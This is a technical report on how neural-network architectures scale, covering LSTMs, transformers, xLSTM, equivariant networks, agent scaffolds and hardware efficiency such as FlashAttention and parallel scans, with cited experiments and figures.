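Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. The team tried to improve its LSTMs, but two-layer models did worse than one-layer ones at every size. Removing dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 and cut its reducible error by 13%. An untuned comparison can therefore substantially understate how well LSTMs perform. Untried settings could narrow the gap with transformers or change how quickly LSTMs improve with scale.

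### Mixture-of-experts, recurrent and hybrid designs

Not all recurrent networks (networks that carry a summary forward) share the LSTM's weakness. xLSTM is a newer recurrent network whose developers include Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared it with transformers modelled on Meta's Llama 2. They trained models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters in 672 runs, each using between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The largest run used more than 400,000 times as much compute as the largest in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

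xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every budget. The reason seems to be that it costs less to run on each token. In a transformer, every token has to be compared with all the earlier ones, so the cost of attention grows with the square of the passage's length. xLSTM's cost grows only in proportion to length, which leaves more compute for a bigger network. Once Beck and colleagues compared models of equal size, each trained with the best amount of data, the two designs had about the same loss.

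Beck and colleagues' exponents don't support their conclusion that xLSTM "outscales" transformers, if the word means improving faster. With 22 tokens per parameter, the exponent was 0.050 for transformers and 0.047 for xLSTM, and transformers also had slightly larger exponents at every other ratio they compared. At these exponents, xLSTM's saving in compute would shrink by 5% to 14% with each tenfold increase in scale, so xLSTM would stay ahead for a long time. The difference in exponents could also be noise. These exponents are not comparable with Gundlach and colleagues', because Beck and colleagues fitted them without subtracting a floor.

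The passages in the main experiments were 8,192 tokens long, and xLSTM's advantage grew with length. With a prompt of 16,000 tokens, it started answering in 30% to 50% less time than a transformer of the same size. However, xLSTM's developers ran these tests themselves, and they measured loss and speed but not performance on tasks. Those measures can diverge from task performance, as the MLP-Mixer shows. The transformers in the comparison were also plain ones, without a mixture of experts.

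A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This lets developers add parameters without adding much computation per token. In Tay and colleagues' experiments, the large Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, reached a loss of 1.56 with a third less compute per pass than the ordinary large transformer, which reached 1.61. The next larger Switch Transformer did worse, at 1.62, but the researchers warn that they had scaled it badly.

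After reviewing other comparisons, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that mixture-of-experts training gives at most a twofold gain. They treat this gain as the same at every scale, though they are less confident about this than about their other results. Researchers have since found better ways to increase the number of experts as models grow, and the gain from these may depend on scale.

State-space models are closely related to recurrent networks. Both carry forward a summary of fixed size, so the computation they need grows in proportion to the length of the text. In experiments that Beck and colleagues review, Shen and colleagues found in 2024 that several designs with this property scaled about as well as transformers. Poli and colleagues found the same year that hybrids, which combine such layers with attention, could do better than transformers alone. None of these results shows a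 newer design's advantage over the transformer growing with scale, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. They mostly show savings that change little with scale, or whose change nobody has measured well.

### Progress relative to which design

When the size of an improvement depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at twofold when measured against ordinary transformers.

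If a laboratory invented nothing after 2023 but kept enlarging its training runs at the usual pace, its gain over LSTMs could grow 63% a year, from 3,360-fold to about 14,600-fold by 2026. Its gain over ordinary transformers would not grow, assuming that mixture-of-experts gains don't increase with scale.

There is therefore no single way to divide past progress between human ideas and computation. Most of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM appears only in large runs, so without the extra compute its invention would have brought a gain of perhaps a factor of ten. But if nobody had invented the transformer, the extra compute would have gone into a design that used it poorly. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the steady pace of progress in the historical data may largely reflect steady growth in budgets, and that limits on compute could therefore slow algorithmic progress too.

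### Choosing a design from small experiments

Laboratories test most ideas on small models because large ones are expensive to train. At the H100 rental price and efficiency given in the first section, a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP costs about $3 and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP about $3.1 million. Trying 50 designs costs about $150 at the smaller size and $155 million at the larger.

Researchers who test only small models can reject the design that would work best at large scale. A speech laboratory that compared only small models would have kept the LSTM, and one that tested small language models on SuperGLUE would have chosen the Evolved Transformer. Some designs may perform worse than today's at every size researchers normally test, yet perform better at the sizes used for products. Nobody knows how many, because researchers usually discard such designs before training a large version.

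Running each design at several sizes and comparing slopes is a better method, but it requires precise measurements. Suppose two designs have the same reducible error at 10¹⁷ FLOP, and their scaling exponents are 0.09 and 0.10. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the better design's reducible error is only 4.5% lower, but it needs only a fifth of the compute to match the error the other design reaches at 10²⁴ FLOP. A laboratory would have to detect that 4.5% difference and be sure it came from the architecture rather than from something like dropout, whose effect on Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM was nearly three times as large.

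Good comparisons therefore take a lot of compute and skilled work. Beck and colleagues compared two architectures on one kind of text using 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost about $1 million at the same rental price. They still found it too expensive to tune every setting separately for each model size. A developer can spend less by dropping designs that are clearly worse at several sizes and paying for bigger runs only when the curves are converging. Even then, someone has to judge how much of a poor result is due to the design and how much to the settings.

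### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

The estimate of a halving every eight months, or about 2.8-fold a year, covers pretraining only. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked instead at what finished models can do, which also captures improvements in the later stages of training. They applied the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to the results of 179 models on 38 tests, then assumed that

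capability = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, methods were improving as much as if compute had grown by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The uncertainty is large because k comes from only three families of Meta's models, with four models in each.

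| Family | k | Yearly gain from better methods | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A low k means extra compute did little for that family, so under the formula, methods account for more of the general improvement. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. When they followed the models with the best methods for their compute, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold a year. They also had too little data to test whether k had changed. The sixfold figure therefore depends on the same assumption as the 2024 estimate, that better methods save an equal share of compute at every scale.

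Another method, which tracks over time the least compute used to train a model to a given capability, gives higher figures. For models released from 2023 to 2025, that minimum fell about 16-fold a year by the median across capability levels, and nearly 60-fold by a weighted average. At individual levels, the rate ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, which critics take as a sign that the method is unreliable. One of the steepest declines began with Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that took an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with far less about a week later, too soon for better training methods to explain the difference. However, leaving out the most suspicious models lowered the weighted average only to 44-fold and didn't change the median.

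A larger objection is that this method measures how quickly others catch up. A developer can train on an existing model's answers to match it, and the compute used to produce the original isn't counted in the follower's total. Newer models may also have been trained more on the kinds of questions in the tests, and many use extra inference compute to reason before answering. The training compute needed to match last year's best model can therefore fall 20-fold in a year, while new methods bring a much smaller gain to the developer of this year's best model, who has no better model to copy.

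## Built-in assumptions: when human design helps and when it hinders

Many better methods need less compute because their designers built an assumption about the task into the architecture. A convolutional network, for example, assumes that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. If Sutton is right, such assumptions should help less as computation grows, and may eventually get in the way. Researchers have tested this on images and molecules by training networks with and without built-in assumptions at several scales.

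### What convolution saves

Take a grey picture 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high, and a layer that turns its 1,024 pixels into another grid of the same size. In a multi-layer perceptron, each output has a separate weight, or adjustable multiplier, for every pixel. A convolutional layer calculates each output from a square of 3 × 3 pixels and uses the same nine weights for every square. These are the counts if we ignore the picture's edges:

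| Layer | Weights | Multiplications per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Every output uses every pixel | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Each output uses nine nearby pixels, with its own weights | 9,216 | 9,216 |
| Each output uses nine nearby pixels, with shared weights (convolution) | 9 | 9,216 |

Limiting each output to nearby pixels reduces both parameters and computation. Sharing the weights greatly reduces the data needed for training, though it doesn't reduce computation any further. A 3 × 3 pattern can appear in 900 places in this picture, and an example from any of them improves the same nine weights in the convolutional layer.

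Training can't correct a false assumption built into a model's design. For example, a digit reader designed to ignore rotation has to give the same answer for a 6 and a 9, since one is the other upside down. If each of the ten digits makes up a tenth of the test, the reader can't score above 90%. In the scaling law L(C) = E + aC^(−α), where L is the loss and C is the compute used in training, this mistake raises E, the level below which the loss can't fall. A true assumption can lower a, which reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss by a constant factor, or raise α, which makes that factor grow as compute increases.

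Some assumptions are too restrictive even though they aren't exactly false. If each layer of a convolutional network combines 3 × 3 squares, the network needs 16 layers for a single output to depend on the full width of a 32-pixel picture. Designers can reduce the number of layers needed by shrinking the picture between them, but a shallow convolutional network still can't relate distant details, however long it trains.

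### Convolutional networks against vision transformers

The vision transformer drops most of these restrictions. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts each picture into square patches and feeds them to a standard transformer as if they were words. Any patch can use information from any other from the first layer, and the network has to learn from examples which patches are neighbours.

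When trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, vision transformers scored a few percentage points below similarly sized ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks. They overtook ResNets when trained on 14 million to 300 million pictures. In one test, a small vision transformer did much worse than a ResNet that used similar compute when both trained on 9 million pictures, but better when both trained on 90 million. The largest vision transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet after 2,500 core-days of training on Google's TPU chips, while a large ResNet reached 87.54% after 9,900. When data was plentiful, vision transformers generally needed a quarter to half as much compute as ResNets to reach the same accuracy.

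During training, the network also learned some of what its designers had left out. Its codes for patch positions were more similar for patches that were close together or in the same row or column. Some parts of the early layers drew mainly on nearby patches, much as convolution does.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) likewise teaches that transformers scale better than convolutional networks. But the ResNet, the convolutional network used in that comparison, was an old design by then. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presented a modernised convolutional network that competed well with the leading vision transformers. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) then trained a convolutional design called NFNet with an amount of computing power previously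 used only for transformers. They trained it on about 4 billion labelled images, without changing the architecture, and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. For the transformers, they estimated the computing time on the same type of chip.

| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | TPU core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.4% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
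| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

The comparison is imperfect because the transformers had trained on an earlier version of the picture collection, with about 3 billion images, and NFNet's developers had tuned their network for this particular chip. The comparison also covers only the labelling of photographs. Still, it shows little sign that convolution holds a network back when pictures are plentiful, as the usual story claims, though convolution does help when they are scarce. Much of the transformer's early lead probably came from being compared with an older convolutional network.

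Smith and colleagues say their result "reinforces the bitter lesson", because compute and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. Sutton's lesson was stronger. He wrote that built-in knowledge eventually inhibits progress, whereas here it only stopped making a difference. The transformer did have another advantage, because developers can use similar components for text, pictures and other kinds of data.

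Building an assumption into a network doesn't guarantee that the trained network will satisfy it. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measured how consistently image networks responded when the picture shifted or turned. Model size, the amount of data and the training method could affect this consistency more than the architecture did. Convolutional networks lost some of their built-in consistency through aliasing, the distortion that appears when a grid of pixels is too coarse to capture an image's detail.

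### Rotation in physics

The assumptions behind convolution are only roughly true of photographs, since the sky is usually at the top. Some assumptions in physics are exactly true. For example, rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network is equivariant to rotation if rotating its input always rotates its output in the same way.

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested the value of this property on simulated objects that fall and collide. Given two snapshots of three to ten objects, a network had to predict the next snapshot. The study compared an ordinary transformer with one whose arithmetic respects rotations, shifts and reflections exactly, using between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ FLOP per model.

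At every budget, the equivariant transformer's error was about half the ordinary transformer's. The scaling exponents, 0.236 and 0.268, were too close to distinguish, so the advantage from the built-in assumption neither grew nor clearly shrank with more compute. With an exponent of 0.268, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times the compute to halve its error and match the equivariant one. But Brehmer and colleagues measured compute in theoretical FLOP, and two models with the same FLOP count could differ tenfold in actual training time. The equivariant code used the chips particularly inefficiently, so most of the 13-fold advantage could disappear if compute were measured in chip-hours.

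With little data, the gap was much wider. It closed when the researchers trained the ordinary transformer for thousands of passes through the data, adding randomly rotated and shifted copies of the examples. This technique, called data augmentation, puts the human knowledge into the examples instead of the architecture.

Even the ordinary transformer had several built-in assumptions. Both networks ignored the order in which they received the pieces of each object, and both had to move every object as a rigid whole. In early tests, enforcing rigidity substantially improved predictions. The experiment therefore measured the value of adding one more assumption to a network that already had several.

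### What AlphaFold 3 left out

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, had a lot of knowledge about proteins built into it. Its final stage described each amino acid, the building block of a protein, by a rigid frame and a set of angles, and its training penalised shapes that broke the rules of chemistry. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) wanted the next version, described in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, to handle DNA, RNA, drug molecules and metal ions as well. Frames and angles designed for amino acids fit these badly.

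Abramson and colleagues replaced AlphaFold 2's final stage with a diffusion model, which starts with atoms in random positions and repeatedly removes noise until a structure emerges. The model works directly on atomic coordinates and needs no chemistry penalties. It has no built-in equivariance, and is trained on randomly rotated and shifted structures instead. The review *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* observes that the new stage abandoned almost everything people had thought made AlphaFold 2 successful. Abramson and colleagues already had reason to doubt that belief, since removing most of the old stage's complexity had reduced AlphaFold 2's accuracy only modestly.

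AlphaFold 3 predicted protein complexes more accurately than its predecessor. It also beat standard programs for fitting drug molecules into proteins, even though those programs had information from the solved structure. The team changed too many things at once to show that removing assumptions caused the improvement. They also kept a large specialised component, with 48 blocks that track the relationship between every pair of molecular units.

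The looser design introduced a new error, sometimes predicting neat, compact shapes for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. To stop this, the team used training examples to bring back some of the old design's behaviour. They added structures predicted by a version of AlphaFold 2, which usually drew such regions as long, loose loops.

Other systems have removed more. *SimpleFold* (2025) predicts protein shapes with general-purpose transformer blocks. It uses neither the pair component nor AlphaFold 2's triangle updates, which keep the relationships among any three building blocks consistent, as the sides of a triangle must be. *Proteina* (2025), which generates new protein structures, makes triangle layers optional. They improve results but use so much computation and memory that they limit the size of the model. Their computation grows with the number of triples, so a protein twice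 as long takes about eight times as much computation.

### Models of atoms and molecules

Calculating the forces between atoms from quantum mechanics is slow, so chemists train neural networks called interatomic potentials on the results and use the networks to simulate materials and molecules. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four designs for these networks on up to 34 million molecular structures. All four were message-passing networks, which repeatedly update their description of each atom using the descriptions of its neighbours.

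| Design | Treatment of rotation | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | Learned from data | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Built in, using simple arrows | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Built in, using distances and angles | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Built in, using more detailed geometric quantities | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

Here the assumption raised α, so its value grew with scale, the opposite of what one would expect from Sutton's argument. The ranking of the slopes stayed the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in hours on identical chips instead of FLOP. Penalising the plain network for giving inconsistent answers when molecules were rotated didn't improve its slope.

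The designs differ in more than symmetry, so part of the gap in the table may come from a weakness of plain message passing. The plain network got worse with more layers, while the equivariant ones kept improving up to 12 to 16 layers. The researchers also left out ordinary transformers because they couldn't train them stably. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, trained one on the same family of data. Their billion-parameter transformer was competitive with an eSEN network trained with the same compute.

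Kreiman and colleagues gave their transformer only the atoms' types and coordinates, plus overall properties such as electric charge. It learned to attend less to distant atoms, and in its early layers attention fell off sharply at around 6 to 12 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Designers of specialised networks usually set a distance cutoff by hand in the same range. In sparse regions, the transformer's later layers attended over longer distances, an adjustment a fixed cutoff can't make.

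In materials science, too, a network without built-in rotational symmetry has caught up with those that have it. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained PET, an unconstrained network with 730 million parameters. It scored 0.924 on a standard test of finding stable materials, and the best equivariant network scored 0.925. PET took more passes through the data, but each pass took less computation, which largely made up for the extra passes. The researchers averaged PET's predictions over many rotations of each structure, but this made a significant difference only to how accurately it placed the atoms.

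The unconstrained networks have learned the symmetry only approximately. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) tested many models for consistency under rotation. Those with built-in equivariance scored above 0.98 out of 1, while PET and two other unconstrained families scored close to zero. PET predicts materials well, so the test must be strict, but a user who needs exact symmetry can't get it from scale alone. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) describes a continuing debate over whether to build equivariance in or have models learn it.

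### Hand-written workflows around language models

Developers who build agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools, now face a similar choice. They must decide how elaborate to make the scaffold, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control logic around the model. A simple scaffold lets the model run commands until it has finished. An elaborate one might make it write a plan, search the files in a fixed order, draft several solutions and have a second model grade them. Each of these steps reflects a human assumption about how to do the work.

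Ethan Mollick, a management scholar quoted in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, expects agents that learn from examples of good results to make many such workflows unnecessary. Some evidence from coding supports this view. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collected scores for the same models in different scaffolds.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference |
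|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20 points |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% | 4.4 points |

The newer models scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, only 0.8 points below the best result from a full-featured one. For this kind of task, a better model has made most of the extra features unnecessary. The evidence is rough, because the second row mixes two models and covers fewer scaffolds. Developers' own scaffolds also still beat the best open-source ones by 2 to 4 points on Claude and Gemini models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* attributes this lead to choices such as better prompts and selecting among several answers.

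*AgentSynth* (2025) found that a scaffold with planning and self-checking roughly doubled the success of two weaker models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, on the easiest computer tasks. If models learn to plan and check their own work as they improve, the benefit of such scaffolds should fade. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered this prediction and tested it on questions that require research and tool use. He gave five models from three companies the same questions in three scaffolds: a simple loop of reasoning and acting, a planner followed by an executor, and a team with a planner, an actor and a rater.

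On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from structured scaffolds, contrary to the prediction that weaker models would benefit more. Weaker models did benefit more on the easier questions in one version of the analysis. The team scaffold beat the simple loop for Anthropic's models but not for Google's or OpenAI's. A scaffold that suits one model may therefore be useless for another, so developers have to test it again whenever they change models.

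A scaffold's effect also depends on how much freedom it leaves the agent. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) compared agents that choose training data for other models. Light scaffolds, which offered advice, made results less variable but didn't improve the best one. With these, the agents mentioned more sophisticated ideas but mostly carried out simple ones such as length filters. Heavy scaffolds, which imposed a research procedure, changed what the agents did and could improve or worsen the results, depending on the procedure.

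*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) takes a middle approach, using one general scaffold for puzzles, mazes and command-line work. The scaffold's developers write no control logic for any particular environment, but the agent can build specialised tools as it works. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which a better model or more reasoning often helped more than changing the scaffold.

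### When to build an assumption in

The first check is whether a built-in assumption holds for every case the system will meet. AlphaFold 2's frames suited proteins and became a burden only when the task grew beyond them. Even an exact symmetry can have awkward effects. Bigi and colleagues describe a simulation of titanium that starts from an unstable cubic arrangement. In an equivariant model, the forces cancel exactly, so the atoms don't move. PET's small symmetry errors upset this balance, and the atoms settle into a more stable arrangement. The same errors can disrupt automatic software that expects perfect symmetry.

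If a built-in assumption slows the hardware, it helps only when its compute-equivalent gain is larger than the slowdown. A design that needs 13 times fewer FLOP but runs ten times slower saves only 23% of the chip time. Better software can reduce the slowdown, however. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it made two equivariant designs train five to ten times faster. Training one on over 100 million structures now takes 100 to 750 hours of chip time, or roughly $300 to $2,000 at the H100 rental price used earlier, and the results are on a par with the best models.

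Building in an assumption makes more sense when data is scarce, but a network can learn some assumptions from examples far more easily than others. Bigi and colleagues estimated how many altered copies of a structure a network would need to learn each symmetry.

| Change that should leave the energy the same | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Reflecting the structure | 2 |
| Rotating it | about 20,000 |
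| Shifting it within a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide | about 1 million |
| Listing 30 neighbouring atoms in a different order | about 2.7 × 10³² |

A large collection contains similar groups of atoms at many angles, so a network can realistically learn to handle rotation from the data. But no collection could contain every order of 30 atoms, and nearly all modern designs build in the rule that order doesn't matter. More data doesn't always help. When Kavanagh and colleagues increased their data from 10.5 million structures to 113 million, their predictions of which materials are stable barely improved. The errors were largest for compounds of metals such as iron and manganese, which the collections describe inconsistently, and building in rotation doesn't fix that inconsistency.

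Finally, an assumption does less harm if the model can learn to work around it or the developer can change it later. A potential can predict forces directly, which is two to three times faster, or derive them from the energy, which guarantees that a simulation conserves energy. Bigi and colleagues started training with direct prediction and switched to the energy-based method near the end, which saves computation and often improves accuracy. *AutoScaffold* (2026) does the reverse with language models, removing support during training rather than adding a constraint. An AI teacher writes hints and partial solutions for a student model, revises them as the student improves, and withdraws them once the student can manage alone.

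## How well an architecture fits the hardware

Fewer FLOP don't always mean less chip time, as the equivariant networks in the previous section illustrate. A chip's rated speed assumes that it spends all its time multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Real programs also fetch data from memory, wait for other chips and do sums that the hardware handles slowly. Hardware utilisation is the share of the rated speed that goes into useful arithmetic. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) gives the usual formula:

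utilisation = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / peak FLOP per second

Training a 10-billion-parameter model takes about 60 billion FLOP per token. If an H100 processes 6,600 tokens a second, it does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, a utilisation of 40% of its 16-bit peak. Doubling utilisation would halve the cost of training without changing the scaling laws, which depend only on the FLOP performed.

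### When a chip waits for memory

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can move to and from its main memory. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves. According to *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), the H100 chip can do 2 × 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second on 8-bit numbers and move 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second. It can therefore do about 600 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. If a program does fewer than 600 operations per byte, the chip spends part of its time waiting for data.

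Multiplying two square matrices of width n takes 2n³ FLOP. If each number takes one byte, the chip has to move at least 3n² bytes, so the arithmetic intensity is at most 2n/3 FLOP per byte.

| Width | FLOP per byte | Time for arithmetic | Time for memory | Highest possible utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 1 nanosecond | 9 nanoseconds | 11% |
| 896 | 597 | 719 nanoseconds | 719 nanoseconds | 100% |
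| 4,000 | 2,667 | 64,000 nanoseconds | 14,000 nanoseconds | 100% |

A chip with ten times the arithmetic speed would multiply matrices of width 100 no faster. Architectures built from large matrix multiplications can use nearly all of a chip's arithmetic capacity, while others use very little of it. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured 1.43% utilisation for a recommendation model that mostly looks up entries in large tables.

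### Reading in order or all at once

An LSTM can't start on token 500 until it has finished token 499. One layer therefore needs 1,000 consecutive steps to read a 1,000-token text, however many chips are available. During training, the whole text is available from the start, so one transformer layer can process every position in a single round of matrix multiplications. A 12-layer transformer takes 12 rounds, while a 12-layer LSTM takes 1,011 steps, since each layer can follow one token behind the layer below.

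Developers can keep a chip busier by feeding an LSTM many texts at once. But memory limits how many long texts fit, and the LSTM still has to process each text in order, as Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) pointed out when they introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. Their smaller transformer scored 27.3 on English-to-German translation, on a 100-point version of BLEU. Google's recurrent system GNMT scored 24.6 with seven times the reported training compute. Vaswani and colleagues estimated compute from training time and chip speed, so the difference in compute includes any benefit from keeping the chips busier.

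The transformer's drawback is that it compares every token with every other. If each token is a list of d numbers, attention over n tokens takes roughly n²d operations per layer, while a recurrent layer takes roughly nd². With d at 512, as in the original transformer, attention takes fewer operations than recurrence for texts under 512 tokens, about twice as many at 1,000 tokens, and nearly 200 times as many at 100,000.

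The transformer also loses its parallelism when it generates text, because each new token depends on the ones before it. If an H100 runs a 10-billion-parameter model with 8-bit parameters for one user, each token takes 3 milliseconds of reading parameters from memory and a hundredth of a millisecond of arithmetic. Serving 300 users together would roughly balance the two, because the chip could read each parameter once and use it for all of them. Another remedy is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a 501-billion-parameter model from the American company Reflection, describes a drafting model of 1.9 billion parameters.

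### FlashAttention

For a 1,024-token text, attention produces tables of about a million scores each. Standard programs write these tables to main memory, read them back to turn the scores into proportions, and then write and read them again. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, cut the tables into blocks that fit in the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units. The program keeps a running maximum and total so that the blocks still add up to the exact answer. During training it recalculates scores instead of storing them, which adds arithmetic but saves time:

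| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 66.6 billion FLOP | 75.2 billion FLOP |
| Memory traffic | 40.3 gigabytes | 4.4 gigabytes |
| Time | 41.7 milliseconds | 7.3 milliseconds |

Earlier approximate versions of attention needed much less arithmetic, but many ran no faster than standard attention. FlashAttention trained the language model GPT-2 up to three times as fast as common software did, but it beat the record training time for another model, BERT-large, by only 15%. FlashAttention's arithmetic still grows with the square of the input's length. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that the speedups depend on features of particular chips.

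Attention code has to be optimized again for new chips. Nvidia's B200 multiplies matrices more than twice as fast as the H100, but each of its processors calculates exponentials no faster per clock cycle, and attention needs an exponential for every score. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) replaced some of the exponentials with polynomials that other parts of the chip can calculate. It reached 71% of the B200's peak and ran up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's own library. Later that year, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) gained another 7.3% on average.

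### Parallel scans for recurrent networks

Some recurrent networks can also avoid reading in order. Suppose each step multiplies the summary h by one number and adds another, so that h₁ = a₁h₀ + b₁ and h₂ = a₂h₁ + b₂. Substituting the first into the second gives

h₂ = a₂a₁h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

which is a single step of the same form. A parallel scan combines neighbouring steps into pairs, then pairs of pairs, and covers 1,000 tokens in 10 rounds. State-space models such as Mamba train this way.

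An LSTM's steps can't be combined as easily, because its update formula isn't linear. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) start with a guess at all 1,000 summaries. They replace the formula near that guess with a linear one, solve it with a scan, and repeat with the improved guess. Three repetitions were enough for every network they tried, though the theory guarantees success only after as many repetitions as there are tokens. The method ran up to 665 times as fast as going step by step.

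| One layer, 1,000 tokens | Rounds in training | Steps in writing |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| LSTM variant in ParaRNN | about 30 | 1,000 |
| State-space model | 10 | 1,000 |
| Transformer | 1 | 1,000 |

To keep the scan's computation manageable, Danieli and colleagues simplified the LSTM so that the parts of its summary no longer mix from one token to the next, and they borrowed components from Mamba. At 7 billion parameters, this variant had a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of 9.16, better than their transformer's 9.55 but worse than Mamba2's 8.62. The LSTMs that fell so far behind in Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments may therefore be a poor guide to what recurrent networks can do, although this variant was heavily modified.

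Linear updates also have a drawback. In a test of whether a string contains an odd number of ones, single-layer versions of Mamba2 and the transformer did little better than guessing, while the LSTM variant got every answer right. *Parallel Recursive LSTM* (2026) keeps the nonlinear updates but merges summaries in a tree, so it needs neither a linear formula nor repeated guesses.

### The hardware lottery

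In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Her earliest example is Charles Babbage's analytical engine of 1837, a programmable computer that he designed but never built, partly because he couldn't get parts made precisely enough. Others had to rediscover his ideas a century later.

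Neural networks are the main example in Sara Hooker's paper "The Hardware Lottery". Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors (CPUs) were badly suited to multiplying matrices. In the 2000s they began to use graphics processing units (GPUs), which chip makers had designed for films and video games. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 CPU cores to train a neural network to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same job with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

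Most of the specialized AI computers of the 1980s, such as the Connection Machine, were designed for logic programs written in languages like LISP and Prolog. Hooker thinks this helped symbolic AI, the tradition behind expert systems, stay popular for so long. But symbolic AI still lost despite having machines and languages made for it, which shows the limits of her argument. It lost because faster hardware did not reduce the work of writing and maintaining rules.

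Hooker's modern example is the capsule network, an image design meant to fix weaknesses in convolution. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Nobody knows whether it would have succeeded on other chips, and Hooker admits that such counterfactuals are hard to settle. ParaRNN partly tests the same question for the LSTM. With most of the hardware handicap removed, a close relative of the LSTM kept up with a transformer, which suggests that poor hardware fit explains at least some of the LSTM's defeat.

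Chip makers now deliberately design chips to suit particular programs. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so companies choose programs that they expect to last. The B300, for example, calculates exponentials twice as fast as the B200, which removes the bottleneck that Zadouri and colleagues had worked around. This helps transformers and makes it harder for other architectures to compete. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token, could lose out for lack of suitable chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), however, argues that researchers can influence chip design and can prepare algorithms for new hardware before it is widely available.

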